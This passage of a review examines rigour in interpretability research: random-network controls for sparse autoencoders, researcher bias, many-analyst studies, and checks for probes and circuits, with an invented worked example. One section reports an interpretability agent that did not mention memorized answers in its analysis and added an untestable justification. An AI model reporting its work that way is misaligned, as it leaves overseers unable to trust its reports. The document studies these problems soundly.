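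In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained one, and this gap narrowed as the models got larger. The dictionaries also rebuilt the activations of random networks about as accurately as those of trained ones, but often did far worse on the control. Heap and colleagues got similar results when they trained some of the dictionaries on a billion tokens.

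The explanation score was also a poor guide to dictionary quality. For Pythia-1B, the researchers trained much smaller dictionaries, with only twice as many entries as the activations have dimensions and four entries active at a time. These dictionaries left out much more of the activations, but their explanations scored about as well.

Researchers can't compare trained and random networks by how much the dictionary's reconstruction harms their predictions, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without the dictionary.

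### Where did the trained networks differ?

Many entries for the random networks responded to a single token. One entry from a step 0 network had "papers" in all its top examples. Another, from a fully randomized network, was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama wrongly described it as responding to nouns for people or entities that have authority over something.

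Heap and colleagues therefore propose measuring how widely an entry's activation spreads over different tokens. If pᵢ is the share of its total activation that falls on token i in its top examples, then

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

An entry that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In random networks, entropy was mostly lower, and the features didn't become more complex with depth.

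But a high-entropy entry isn't necessarily abstract. The control had high entropy throughout, because entries that respond to noise are active on many different tokens. The interesting entries respond to many tokens and still have an accurate explanation. In Pythia-6.9B, Heap and colleagues found some of these in the trained network, whereas in the random versions explanations generally got worse as entropy rose. They describe entropy as only an indirect measure of abstractness. An entry for "car", "cars" and "Car" would have entropy above zero without being very abstract.

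### How random layers preserve the structure of text

Text is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given sentence. Suppose an activation is a sum of feature directions,

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where most of the z's are zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

W changes the directions but not the z's. If only the features for "small" and "dogs" were active before, only those two are active afterwards. An autoencoder can find them again along their new directions, unless W has sent those directions to zero or made them too similar.

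The residual stream also keeps the original token vector at every depth, because layers only add to it. The dictionaries for Pythia-6.9B had about 262,000 entries, enough for several per token in its vocabulary of about 50,000. Those for Pythia-70M had only about 33,000, which may be one reason its random versions scored worse. Heap and colleagues also suspect that entries in larger dictionaries are more specific and therefore easier to explain.

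This argument covers only multiplication by a matrix, but MLPs also apply a nonlinear function. Heap and colleagues tested small random MLPs on artificial sparse data, and autoencoders could still rebuild the outputs from a few active entries. The autoencoders did nearly as well when the inputs were Gaussian noise, which has no sparse structure to preserve. Random networks may therefore create sparsity as well as preserve it, and the researchers don't know which matters more in transformers. The explanation scores seem to depend mainly on the text, because they fell to near chance in the control, where tokens no longer had fixed vectors.

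*The Dead Salmons* uses place names to separate what the token vectors contribute from what the layers add. In Pythia-160M, a probe explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude using only the learned token vectors. After these vectors passed through layers with random weights, the probe still explained about 38%. The last trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the model does learn to represent location in its layers. But a probe on a late layer would greatly overstate how much the layers contribute, because much of the information was already in the token vectors.

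So an entry for "papers" in a random network is a correct finding about the text and about what the network preserves, but it isn't evidence that the network learned anything. Heap and colleagues accept that preserving sparse structure could count as a basic form of computation, which the autoencoder may describe faithfully.

Trained and random networks are easier to tell apart when the concepts are less directly visible in the input. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which autoencoders extracted meaningful structure from chess games much better with trained transformers than with random ones. They suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, isn't necessarily rare in the way a particular word is.

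### Random dictionaries for a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and made part of the dictionary random. They trained autoencoders on real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and compared ordinary dictionaries with three restricted kinds:

- With a frozen decoder, each entry keeps a random direction. The encoder still learns when to activate it.
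- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine which activations each entry responds to. Training adjusts only the entry's threshold and its direction.

The restricted dictionaries scored up to 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. This score measures how accurately GPT-4o-mini can predict whether a passage activates an entry, given a description of that entry. Guessing would score 0.5. In sparse probing, where a probe uses only the entry that best predicts a concept, the restricted dictionaries scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

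They scored 0.73 and 0.72 for causal editing. In this test, researchers copy some of the entry values for one city, such as Tokyo, into a sentence about another, such as Paris. The model should then say that Paris is in Japan but that people there still speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the other facts unchanged.

These figures come from different restricted dictionaries, and none of the three matched the trained dictionary on every test. The table shows results for one kind of autoencoder, BatchTopK, in layer 12:

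| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one entry | Probing, five entries | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the restricted dictionaries "match" trained ones. Across three layers from two language models, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-entry probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Still, the gaps are small given how much of each restricted dictionary is random.

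### How random are these dictionaries?

The soft-frozen decoder, which comes closest to full training, can learn more than its name suggests. We can write a direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction r as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where training can choose any u of length 1 perpendicular to r. If u closely matches a feature of the model, the entry has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically score about 0.02.

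Korznikov and colleagues show that a random start has almost no chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature, but an entry can be useful without being that close. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the learned part from 0.6 to about 0.31. The causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, so most of it doesn't depend on large changes in direction.

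The frozen decoder is a weak test of interpretability and probing because both scores depend on when an entry is active, which its encoder can still learn. The frozen encoder is a stricter test. Only about 30% of its entries scored above 0.7 for interpretability, while the trained average was 0.90. Even so, 30% is a substantial share of entries that seem meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues similarly found that random directions in BERT often look meaningful.

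Causal editing has a different weakness, because an edit that changes nothing still scores about 0.5. It gets no credit for the intended fact but full credit for leaving the others alone. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen dictionary failed to train and explained 0% of the variance. It still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained dictionary, so a small gap in editing scores means very little on that model.

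### Can autoencoders recover features that researchers planted?

Korznikov and colleagues also tested fully trained autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They built the activations from 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of dictionary entries and the correct target for how many should be active.

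When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features; BatchTopK, for example, found 3. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9%, perhaps because its strict limit on active entries leaves fewer alternative solutions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

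Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has found the right features. But the recovery rates depend on how the researchers set up the artificial data. Heap and colleagues also planted 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and ordinary autoencoders recovered them almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was in the right range. Real networks may have more features per dimension than that, but nobody knows how many they have.

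### Are the metrics weak, or the dictionaries?

The experiments on language models mainly show that the metrics are weak. If a random network or a partly random dictionary gets nearly the same score as a trained one, the score can't establish that the trained dictionary has found what the model learned, though it may still have done so. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained transformers than in random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues say that their results are not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

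According to a comment in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, interpretability researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks considered the results of Heap and colleagues valid but thought the automated explanation method was partly responsible for them. Testing whether features reappear with new seeds does separate trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a random GPT-2, the explanations also scored highly, but the features didn't reappear.

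Another possible defense of the dictionaries is that their entries represent concepts in groups rather than individually. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and change entries one at a time, and that restricted dictionaries remain competitive when a probe reads five entries. The first point is good, but the second is less convincing because in layer 12 the trained dictionary's lead over the soft-frozen one grew from about 6 points with one entry to about 13 with five.

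The artificial data provide the most direct evidence against the dictionaries themselves, but this evidence is hard to apply to language models because the planted features were independent of one another, unlike those in real text. On Gemma, restricted TopK dictionaries stayed competitive with fully trained ones, so TopK's success on the artificial data is no reason to trust a TopK dictionary for a real model. We also can't use the failure of the other three to estimate what share of a real model's features they miss.

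## How do researchers' expectations and free choices shape findings?

Comparing a trained network with a random one tests a method but not the choices researchers make while using it, which can mislead even when the method is sound. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to read unclear evidence as support. Researcher degrees of freedom are decisions that a researcher could reasonably make in several ways, such as how much data to collect or which results to exclude. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn described them in a 2011 paper on false positives in psychology. The two problems reinforce each other, because expectations affect which option seems reasonable.

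### From a hunch to a finding

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model has an attention head for negation. In the first sentence they try, one head attends from the verb to "not", and they start calling it the negation head. The table shows choices they might make after seeing some results.

| Choice | What the researcher decides | A reasonable defence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Study negation and drop sentiment, which gave no clear result | Negation is simpler |
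| Prompts | Leave out sentences with "never" | "Never" may work differently |
| Layer | Report only the layer with the clearest effect | Effects often peak in one layer |
| Metric | Report probability, not logit difference | Probability is closer to what users see |
| Threshold | Require 20% of the head's attention, not 50% | Heads often spread their attention |
| Examples | Show the three clearest sentences | Readers need clear illustrations |
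| Stopping | Finish once ablation has the expected effect | The hypothesis has passed a causal test |

If the results had been different, the researcher would have made other choices and could have defended those just as well. The study therefore had little chance of producing evidence against the negation-head hypothesis. Naming the head early adds to the problem, because if the head attends to a comma in the next sentence, someone who already calls it the negation head may decide that the comma marks the end of the negated clause. The researcher may also check for bugs only when a result disappoints them, and so miss mistakes that favour the hypothesis.

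### Six false positives from 120 tests

Suppose a researcher tests ten components in each of twelve layers for a correlation with negation, using the 5% significance level. If none of the 120 components is related to negation, an average of 6 (120 × 0.05) will still pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or 99.8%.

Tests on neighbouring layers usually aren't independent, because the layers share a residual stream. The average number of false positives is still six, but they tend to come in groups. Three adjacent layers may all pass because of one coincidence and be mistaken for a mechanism.

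Picking the best result also exaggerates its size. A chance correlation across 100 sentences is typically about 0.1 in either direction, but the strongest of 120 independent chance correlations would typically be about 0.28.

Statistical corrections only help if the researcher counts every test. Suppose there are five reasonable ways to analyse a single component, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. A researcher who tries all five and reports only one that gives a positive result has up to a 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% chance of a false positive, yet readers see only one test. Looking at the data and running only the most promising analysis has a similar effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the related point that when the evidence doesn't single out one explanation, a false one is more likely to fit by chance if the set of candidates is larger and more complex.

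### An early diagnosis

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too much on intuition. A vivid picture can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the picture is accurate. Researchers who judge pictures by eye may pick the ones that suit them, even unintentionally. They may also see in a picture, as in a Rorschach inkblot, what they already believe.

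One of their examples is saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues found that many of these maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no information about the network. People naturally find edges important, so the maps looked right.

Another example is the "sentiment neuron" that Radford and colleagues found in a language model in 2017. Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest ablated it and found that the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. The network may still use the neuron when it is intact, since other neurons may carry the same information. But the name suggests a larger role than the experiments support.

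In earlier work, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks while discouraging neurons from responding mainly to one class of input. Performance largely held up without such neurons, and some networks performed better. The neurons that are easiest to label may therefore not be the ones that matter most to a network's performance.

Leavitt and Morcos recommend hypotheses that could turn out to be false. "Selective neurons are the foundation of network function" is too vague to test. "Selective neurons exist" is testable, but finding some is little evidence that they matter. A stronger hypothesis predicts that ablating curve neurons will lower accuracy on round objects, and that ablating more selective neurons will lower it more. It also includes a rival prediction, that ablating directions spread across many neurons will do more damage.

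According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, research that uses interventions now states falsifiable hypotheses more often. But to be properly falsifiable, a claim about why a model fails also needs a stable component to refer to, predictable effects and clear criteria for success.

### Do published explanations hold up?

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found questionable explanations while testing an automated researcher. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of known circuits for six tasks. For each component, the agent chose its own experiments and described what the component does. GPT-5 then judged whether the description matched the published one. Agreement was fairly high but rarely perfect, so the researchers examined some of the disagreements.

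In 2024, Tigges and colleagues labelled head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M a "previous-token head" in their study of the task with Mary and John. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show the head attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 examples from the Pile, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. That is still about 63 examples, so a researcher could easily fill a figure with ones that fit the label. The label may fit better on sentences from the original task, since the Pile contains all kinds of text.

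The other case is stronger, because the test used the original task. Prakash and colleagues (2024) had studied how LLaMA-7B completes prompts that list which object is in each of several boxes and end with a phrase such as "Box C contains the". They labelled 40 heads "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the right object and copy it. In the test on 500 prompts, 28 of the 40 attended most strongly to the right object less than half the time, and the rate across all 40 ranged from 2% to 90%. The outputs of five heads pointed most strongly to a wrong object from the prompt more than half the time.

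Many of these heads probably favour the right object, since a random pick among seven boxes would be right only 14% of the time. The heads may also retrieve the object jointly. The label therefore describes some heads well and others only loosely. These results are evidence that the explanations were imprecise, but they don't show confirmation bias, because they don't reveal why the original researchers chose either label.

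The evidence supports published groupings of attention heads more than it supports the groups' labels. Haklay and colleagues swapped weights between pairs of heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Swapping heads that do the same job should change them little. They scored each grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. On five tasks, the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 and random ones between −0.28 and −0.18, so the published groups reflected real similarities between heads.

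### Is agreement with researchers a good test?

These cases show that scoring an agent by whether it reproduces published explanations penalizes it for correctly rejecting a wrong one.

A second problem is that the score does not measure how the agent reached its answer. Haklay and colleagues also gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one step. This version scored about as well as the agent, although it could not run follow-up experiments.

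Claude may also have memorized the answers. When the researchers asked about the circuit for Mary and John, it correctly listed all three Name Mover heads and all four S-Inhibition heads by layer and number. It had not mentioned recognizing the task during its analysis, so the researchers could easily have missed the memorization. Claude didn't recognize the task with boxes, but it guessed an algorithm similar to the published one. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit for Mary and John.

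To find out how much Claude relied on memory, researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its scores fell substantially once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. With less noise, the scores hardly changed. Claude may have used its memory in those cases, or it may have recovered the real pattern despite the noise.

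An automated researcher can also stop once it finds a plausible explanation. The agent's instructions were to try to falsify its hypotheses and test them on new prompts, but also to finish once it considered a hypothesis proved. In one report, it concluded that a Name Mover head identifies the recipients of actions, and added that this "makes evolutionary sense" because human interactions are reciprocal, a claim that no experiment on GPT-2 could test.

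### A post-mortem on two analyses

Abdelhalim and colleagues tested the assumptions behind their own work. They wanted to know how language models represent abstraction, such as the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog", and expected two standard methods to reveal this. One was to predict word properties from BERT's input embeddings. The other was to collect attention weights from every layer and head, select the strongest, and compare them with the relations they expected to find.

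The attention method can easily produce matches by coincidence. If a model has 144 heads and a sentence has ten words, about 14 heads will attend most strongly from "Labradoodle" to "dog" even if each head's target is random.

The method also assumes that the vector at a word's position still represents that word in later layers. The researchers found that by the middle layers, these vectors mixed information from several positions and were much less similar to the original word vectors. The attention maps still looked linguistically structured after the researchers shuffled the word vectors or added noise to the attention scores. This warning is useful, but they give no figures for either result. A drop in similarity doesn't prove that the word's identity is lost, because later layers could store it along different directions.

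They also overstate the problems with the other method. They write that shuffled properties scored "nearly the same" as real ones, but the large gap already described for one dataset (McRae) appears in the other two as well:

| Dataset | Real properties | Shuffled properties | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

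Shuffled properties still scored well above noise, so part of the original score comes from the structure of the datasets. But assigning the properties to the wrong words removed more than half of the original score, so attributing all of it to dataset structure would overstate the negative result.

### Seventy teams and one dataset

A direct way to measure the effect of free choices is to have many people analyse the same data. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) had 70 teams test nine hypotheses, each about whether a particular brain region was active. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, the scans came from 108 people doing a task about risky decisions. The organizers asked the teams to work as they normally would.

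No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and their answers varied considerably. Even teams whose maps of brain activity were very similar at an intermediate stage reached different answers, so later decisions must have caused some of the disagreement. However, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found a significant consensus about which regions were active when they combined the results across teams, so the data did contain a real signal, even though a single team's answer was unreliable.

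Researchers also bet on how many teams would find support for each hypothesis. Even those who knew the dataset expected too many positive results. This suggests that experts are too optimistic about positive findings, though nine hypotheses is a small sample.

Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, discuss the same problem in other fields and note that readers often can't tell how analysts made their choices.

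Some work on language models resembles this comparison, but none of it is a many-team study, in which independent groups would explain the same behaviour in the same model without seeing one another's work. Mahale ran circuit discovery with thousands of combinations of settings, and Miller and colleagues rescored one circuit in several ways. Their results show how much conclusions can change, but not which settings real researchers would choose. Repeated runs of the agent built by Haklay and colleagues are slightly closer to a many-team study, because the agent chose its own experiments each time. On a task about acronyms, its groupings averaged −0.02 on the swapping test, but the best scored 0.30. Every run used the same language model, though, so the runs were less independent than separate teams would be.

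### How direct is the evidence of bias?

Researchers have direct evidence that analysis choices change findings about language models and that some published labels fit poorly. They also have some direct evidence that people see patterns where there are none. For example, both annotators in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT found patterns in some sets of random sentences.

The evidence that researchers steer their choices towards the results they expect comes mainly from other sciences, not from interpretability. *The Dead Salmons* notes, for example, that questionable research practices produced widespread false positives in psychology. Interpretability researchers plausibly do the same, because they also have many options and often want a clear story. But the problem could be much smaller or larger in their field. They have full access to a network and can easily repeat an experiment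 on new inputs, which helps them catch errors. It is just as easy, though, to try dozens of analyses and report only one.

### What can exploratory work establish?

Some researchers would object that strict rules make discovery harder. People need to look at a network before they can form a good hypothesis about it. For example, researchers who had probed the Othello network only for black and white pieces would have missed that it represents pieces as "mine" and "yours". Leavitt and Morcos themselves call intuition "an indispensable first step", and *The Dead Salmons* exempts hypothesis-generating work from its statistical framework.

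This is a good defence of exploring freely, but it covers only some claims. An exploratory study can show that something happened at least once, such as a head attending to the previous token in a particular sentence, and it can justify the time and money for a proper test. It can't show how often the pattern occurs, whether this component matters more than others, or what it normally does. For those claims, researchers need to fix the hypothesis and the analysis first, then test them on data they didn't use to choose either. A few well-chosen sentences could show that the head in Pythia-160M sometimes attends to the previous token, but researchers had to count cases in new text to show that it usually attends to something else.

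## Which checks expose which errors?

No single check exposes every error. For example, comparing a probe's results on the trained model with its results on random networks doesn't test whether the model uses the information the probe finds. The table sorts the main checks by the claim they test.

| Claim | Check | Cost | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information is decodable | Fresh datasets and the full range of activations | New labelled data | A coincidence that the new data share |
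| | Simple baselines, such as counting words | Minutes | Information that the model has but ignores |
| | Randomized controls | One more analysis per control | A wrong label for something the network did learn |
| | Correction for multiple tests | Weaker effects no longer count | Analyses that the researcher ran but did not count |
| Changing it changes the output | Patching, compared with other directions and the whole activation | A few runs per prompt | Effects that arise only when someone intervenes |
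| The model uses it on ordinary inputs | Removing it, to test necessity | A few runs per prompt | Backup routes that hide its contribution |
| The model runs this algorithm | Predictions made before the experiment | Time to work out where rival accounts differ | Rivals that make the same predictions |
| All four | Preregistration | Less freedom to change course | A poor measure in the plan |
| All four | Independent replication | Another team's time | Assumptions that both teams share |

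This example, including its numbers, is invented to show how the checks work together. A researcher claims that a direction in a 32-layer chat model carries the user's age. When users ask about a medicine, the model tends to refer teenagers to their parents and adults to a doctor. The researcher trained a linear probe to tell users under 18 from adults. The probe was most accurate in layer 15, at 91%, and its weights there give the direction.

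### What exactly is the claim?

"Carries" could mean that a probe can extract the user's age, or that the model relies on this direction when it answers. Joshi and colleagues recommend naming the exact quantity in question, which statisticians call the estimand, before choosing a method. They then sort questions onto the three rungs of a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- Association: does the direction's value vary with the user's age?
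- Intervention: does changing the direction change the answer?
- Counterfactual: would this particular user have got a different answer if the direction had had another value?

Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. Even evidence from the same rung as the claim may not be enough, because several explanations may still fit it.

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how papers word their claims. Claude Opus 4.5, with some human oversight, compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases, readers could take the wording to mean more than the method supports, for example when a paper reports a probe result as "the model encodes X". The exact figure is unreliable, because when seven language models repeated the ratings with fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The instructions treat "encodes"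 as a counterfactual claim, while the paper's checklist treats it as an association. This inconsistency somewhat supports the advice to name a quantity, since even specialists haven't settled what the verb means. The researchers stress that they measured wording, not whether the findings are true.

Once the claim is precise, the researcher can preregister it by filing the hypothesis and planned analysis before running the experiment. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, psychology adopted preregistration, larger samples and corrections for multiple tests after its replication crisis. The paper briefly recommends preregistration for interpretability too. Preregistration may protect less here than in psychology, because many experiments on a network take minutes and a researcher can easily run one before filing the plan. A plan is more convincing if it covers data that nobody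 has collected yet.

In the example, the researcher files a plan that sets the layer, the direction, the measures and several predictions. They have not yet justified any of the four claims. The 91% accuracy comes from the same chats they used to choose the layer.

### Is the information there?

*The Dead Salmons* turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to a set of randomized controls, then calculates

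p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (1 + number of controls)

Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the rate of false positives at or below the chosen threshold, however few controls there are. If none of 99 controls scores as high as the trained network, p is 1/100, or 0.01, which is the lowest value possible with 99 controls. With 20 controls, the lowest possible value is just below 0.05.

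This limit matters when a researcher tests many layers. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so testing 32 layers lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.0016. No layer can pass that threshold with fewer than 639 controls. A researcher can use fewer controls by repeating the whole procedure in each one, including the search for the best layer, and comparing only the final scores. The comparison is then fair because every score, including the trained network's, is the best across all the layers.

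A control only works if it destroys the structure being tested. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe has found any real association. Randomizing the layers but keeping the token vectors tests whether the trained layers add anything. *The Dead Salmons* also suggests rotating the activations at random. This can test a claim about single neurons but not a linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives identical answers.

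Many of these controls take little compute, since they need no training and sometimes only one run of the model. Random dictionaries take more. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours to train each of theirs on one A100 graphics processor, so training 99 that way would take about 50 days.

Comparing a probe with random networks removes some false findings. In BERT, only the middle layers significantly beat 100 random networks at identifying parts of speech, although other layers had looked successful when compared with guessing. But passing this test is a low bar, as *The Dead Salmons* acknowledges. Training changes a network in many ways, and beating random networks shows only that some of those changes helped the probe. If teenagers use more slang than adults, a probe meant to detect age could pass by detecting slang instead. Control tasks, which measure how much a probe can memorize,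 don't solve this problem either.

Here is how the age probe does on chats from two other websites, half of them by minors:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the trained model | 84% |
| Classifier that only counts words | 76% |
| Same procedure on 99 randomized networks | 68–77% |

The p-value is 0.01, and the probe beats the word counts by 8 points. The researcher then checks the full range of the direction instead of only its extremes. The average value is −2.1 for 15-year-olds, 1.6 for 25-year-olds, 1.7 for 45-year-olds and 1.6 for 70-year-olds. The direction separates minors from adults but doesn't otherwise track age, so the researcher can claim only that "the user is a minor" is decodable.

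### Does changing it change the answer?

Patching tests whether a direction is sufficient to shift the output, but researchers need a baseline to judge the effect. Random directions are a weak baseline, because two prompts usually differ very little along any one of them. A direction trained the same way for an irrelevant property is a stronger one. Researchers should also patch the whole activation, as Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend, and check that the effect doesn't depend on the part of the direction that later layers can't read.

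In the example, the researcher writes pairs of chats that ask the same question and differ only in how the user describes themselves. The measure is the logit of "doctor" minus the logit of "parents", which averages 2.0 for adults and −1.0 for minors. Copying a minor's activation into the adult's chat gives these results:

| What the researcher patches | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The age direction | 1.2 |
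| The whole activation at the same place | 1.6 |
| A direction trained to detect the user's country | 0.2 |
| The strongest of 99 random directions | 0.1 |

The age direction has a much larger effect than the other directions, and its effect is no larger than that of the whole activation. The researcher can now claim that changing the direction changes the output, at least on these prompts.

### Does the model use it on ordinary chats?

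If the model relies on the direction, removing it should make the model treat minors and adults more alike. Joshi and colleagues regard necessity as a counterfactual claim because it concerns what the model would have done with the same input. This is easier to test in a network than in a patient, because a researcher can rerun the same chat with the direction removed. The researcher still has to decide what to hold fixed, such as whether later components may react to the change.

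Hu and colleagues describe a case from neuroscience in which that choice matters. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing, but the birds recover their song if the region is permanently destroyed. The sudden silencing exaggerates the region's contribution because it also disturbs other regions that depend on it. In language models, removing a component often understates its contribution because other components compensate.

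When the researcher replaces the direction's value with its average on ordinary chats, the difference between how the model answers adults and minors falls from 3.0 to 1.9. Removing the country direction lowers it only to 2.9. A new probe trained on what is left still identifies minors 79% of the time, so the model also holds this information elsewhere. But the researcher can justifiably claim that the model uses the direction on ordinary inputs, where it seems to account for about a third of the difference.

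### Does the model run the proposed algorithm?

When researchers propose an algorithm, they often also name a circuit that carries it out. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed three strict tests for such circuits:

- Equivalence: the circuit should do better than the full model on about half of the inputs and worse on the other half. They allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
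- Independence: after they remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the performance of the full model.
- Minimality: every connection in the circuit should matter. They add random paths to the circuit, measure the effect of removing a connection from one of these, and check whether each original connection has a larger effect than 90% of the random ones.

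The tests covered six circuits. Two came from tiny transformers whose weights other researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. Among the other four, the induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Durs" with "ley" when "Dursley" has appeared before. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in code documentation.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
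|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Mary and John | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Later year | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The circuits that failed are still far from arbitrary. The Mary and John circuit and the later-years circuit matched GPT-2 Small better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the first and about half from the second with little loss of faithfulness.

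Passing these tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit passes each one if the data don't show a flaw. With very few prompts, almost any circuit would pass. Shi and colleagues say they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a flaw. They also applied the Bonferroni correction to the minimality test, which makes it easier to pass because the correction raises the evidence needed to call a connection unnecessary. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that is far too confident on half the inputs and far too unsure on the rest would pass.

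None of these tests shows what the parts of a circuit compute. To find out, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a component supposedly performs and deriving predictions from it. A good prediction specifies where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. Predictions are most useful where they differ from those of rival accounts.

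The researcher proposes that the model infers from the chat whether the user is a minor, stores the result along the direction, and later reads it to decide whom to recommend. The researcher preregistered the prediction that the direction would have its adult value in chats where an adult asks about a medicine for their 12-year-old child. In 140 of 200 such chats, it had the value for minors.

This refutes the proposed algorithm, so the researcher can't claim that the model runs it. It also casts doubt on the label in the other three claims. In nearly all the earlier chats about a minor, the minor was the user, so the evidence supported "the user is a minor" and "the chat is about a minor" equally well. Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem with a direction that seems to represent honesty because the honest texts in the dataset are also the formal ones. They recommend testing a label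 on several sets of examples that separate the properties. The measurements of decoding, patching and removal are still valid, but the researcher chose the new label after seeing the results and now has to test it on new chats.

### What should researchers report?

*The Dead Salmons* proposes the following steps:

1. State the behaviour and inputs, the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error.
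2. Report how much error remains in the best explanation.
3. Work out whether the evidence singles out one explanation. If it doesn't, report the whole set that fits.
4. Estimate the uncertainty, for example by resampling the prompts or by varying seeds and analysis choices.
5. Compare the result with randomized controls.
6. State the scope of the claim and the alternatives that remain open.

A researcher can't make an explanation unique by asking fewer questions, because every question they drop can only let more explanations fit perfectly.

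Joshi and colleagues' checklist overlaps with many of these checks. Researchers using it state the quantity they measured, the rungs of their method and claim, the alternatives they haven't ruled out, the variations they tested and the limits of the result. If the claim is on a higher rung than the method, they should run a stronger experiment or weaken the wording.

The principles of Hu and colleagues are less about reporting than about what to investigate next:

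- Ask how far a result depends on the way it was measured.
- Treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
- Separate information that is present from information that the model uses.
- Separate the finding that a component matters from an account of what it does.
- Find out how the components depend on one another.
- Check what stays the same under new conditions, and reconsider the unit if necessary.

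All three papers advise researchers to limit a claim to what they measured and take rival explanations seriously. *The Dead Salmons* adds numerical uncertainty and randomized controls, which the other two discuss much less. Joshi and colleagues add a way to compare the strength of a claim with the strength of a method, and draw on mathematical results about when data determine a unique answer. Hu and colleagues add the step from separate components to a mechanism. In the age example, following their advice to derive predictions from the proposed role exposed an error that the randomized controls had missed. But these are position papers, and none measures whether researchers who follow its advice make fewer mistakes.

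### Does it help if several methods agree?

Agreement between methods is strong evidence only if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose three methods each have a 10% chance of supporting a false claim. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three support it is only 0.1%. If their errors all come from the same flaw in the dataset, the methods fail together and the chance is still 10%.

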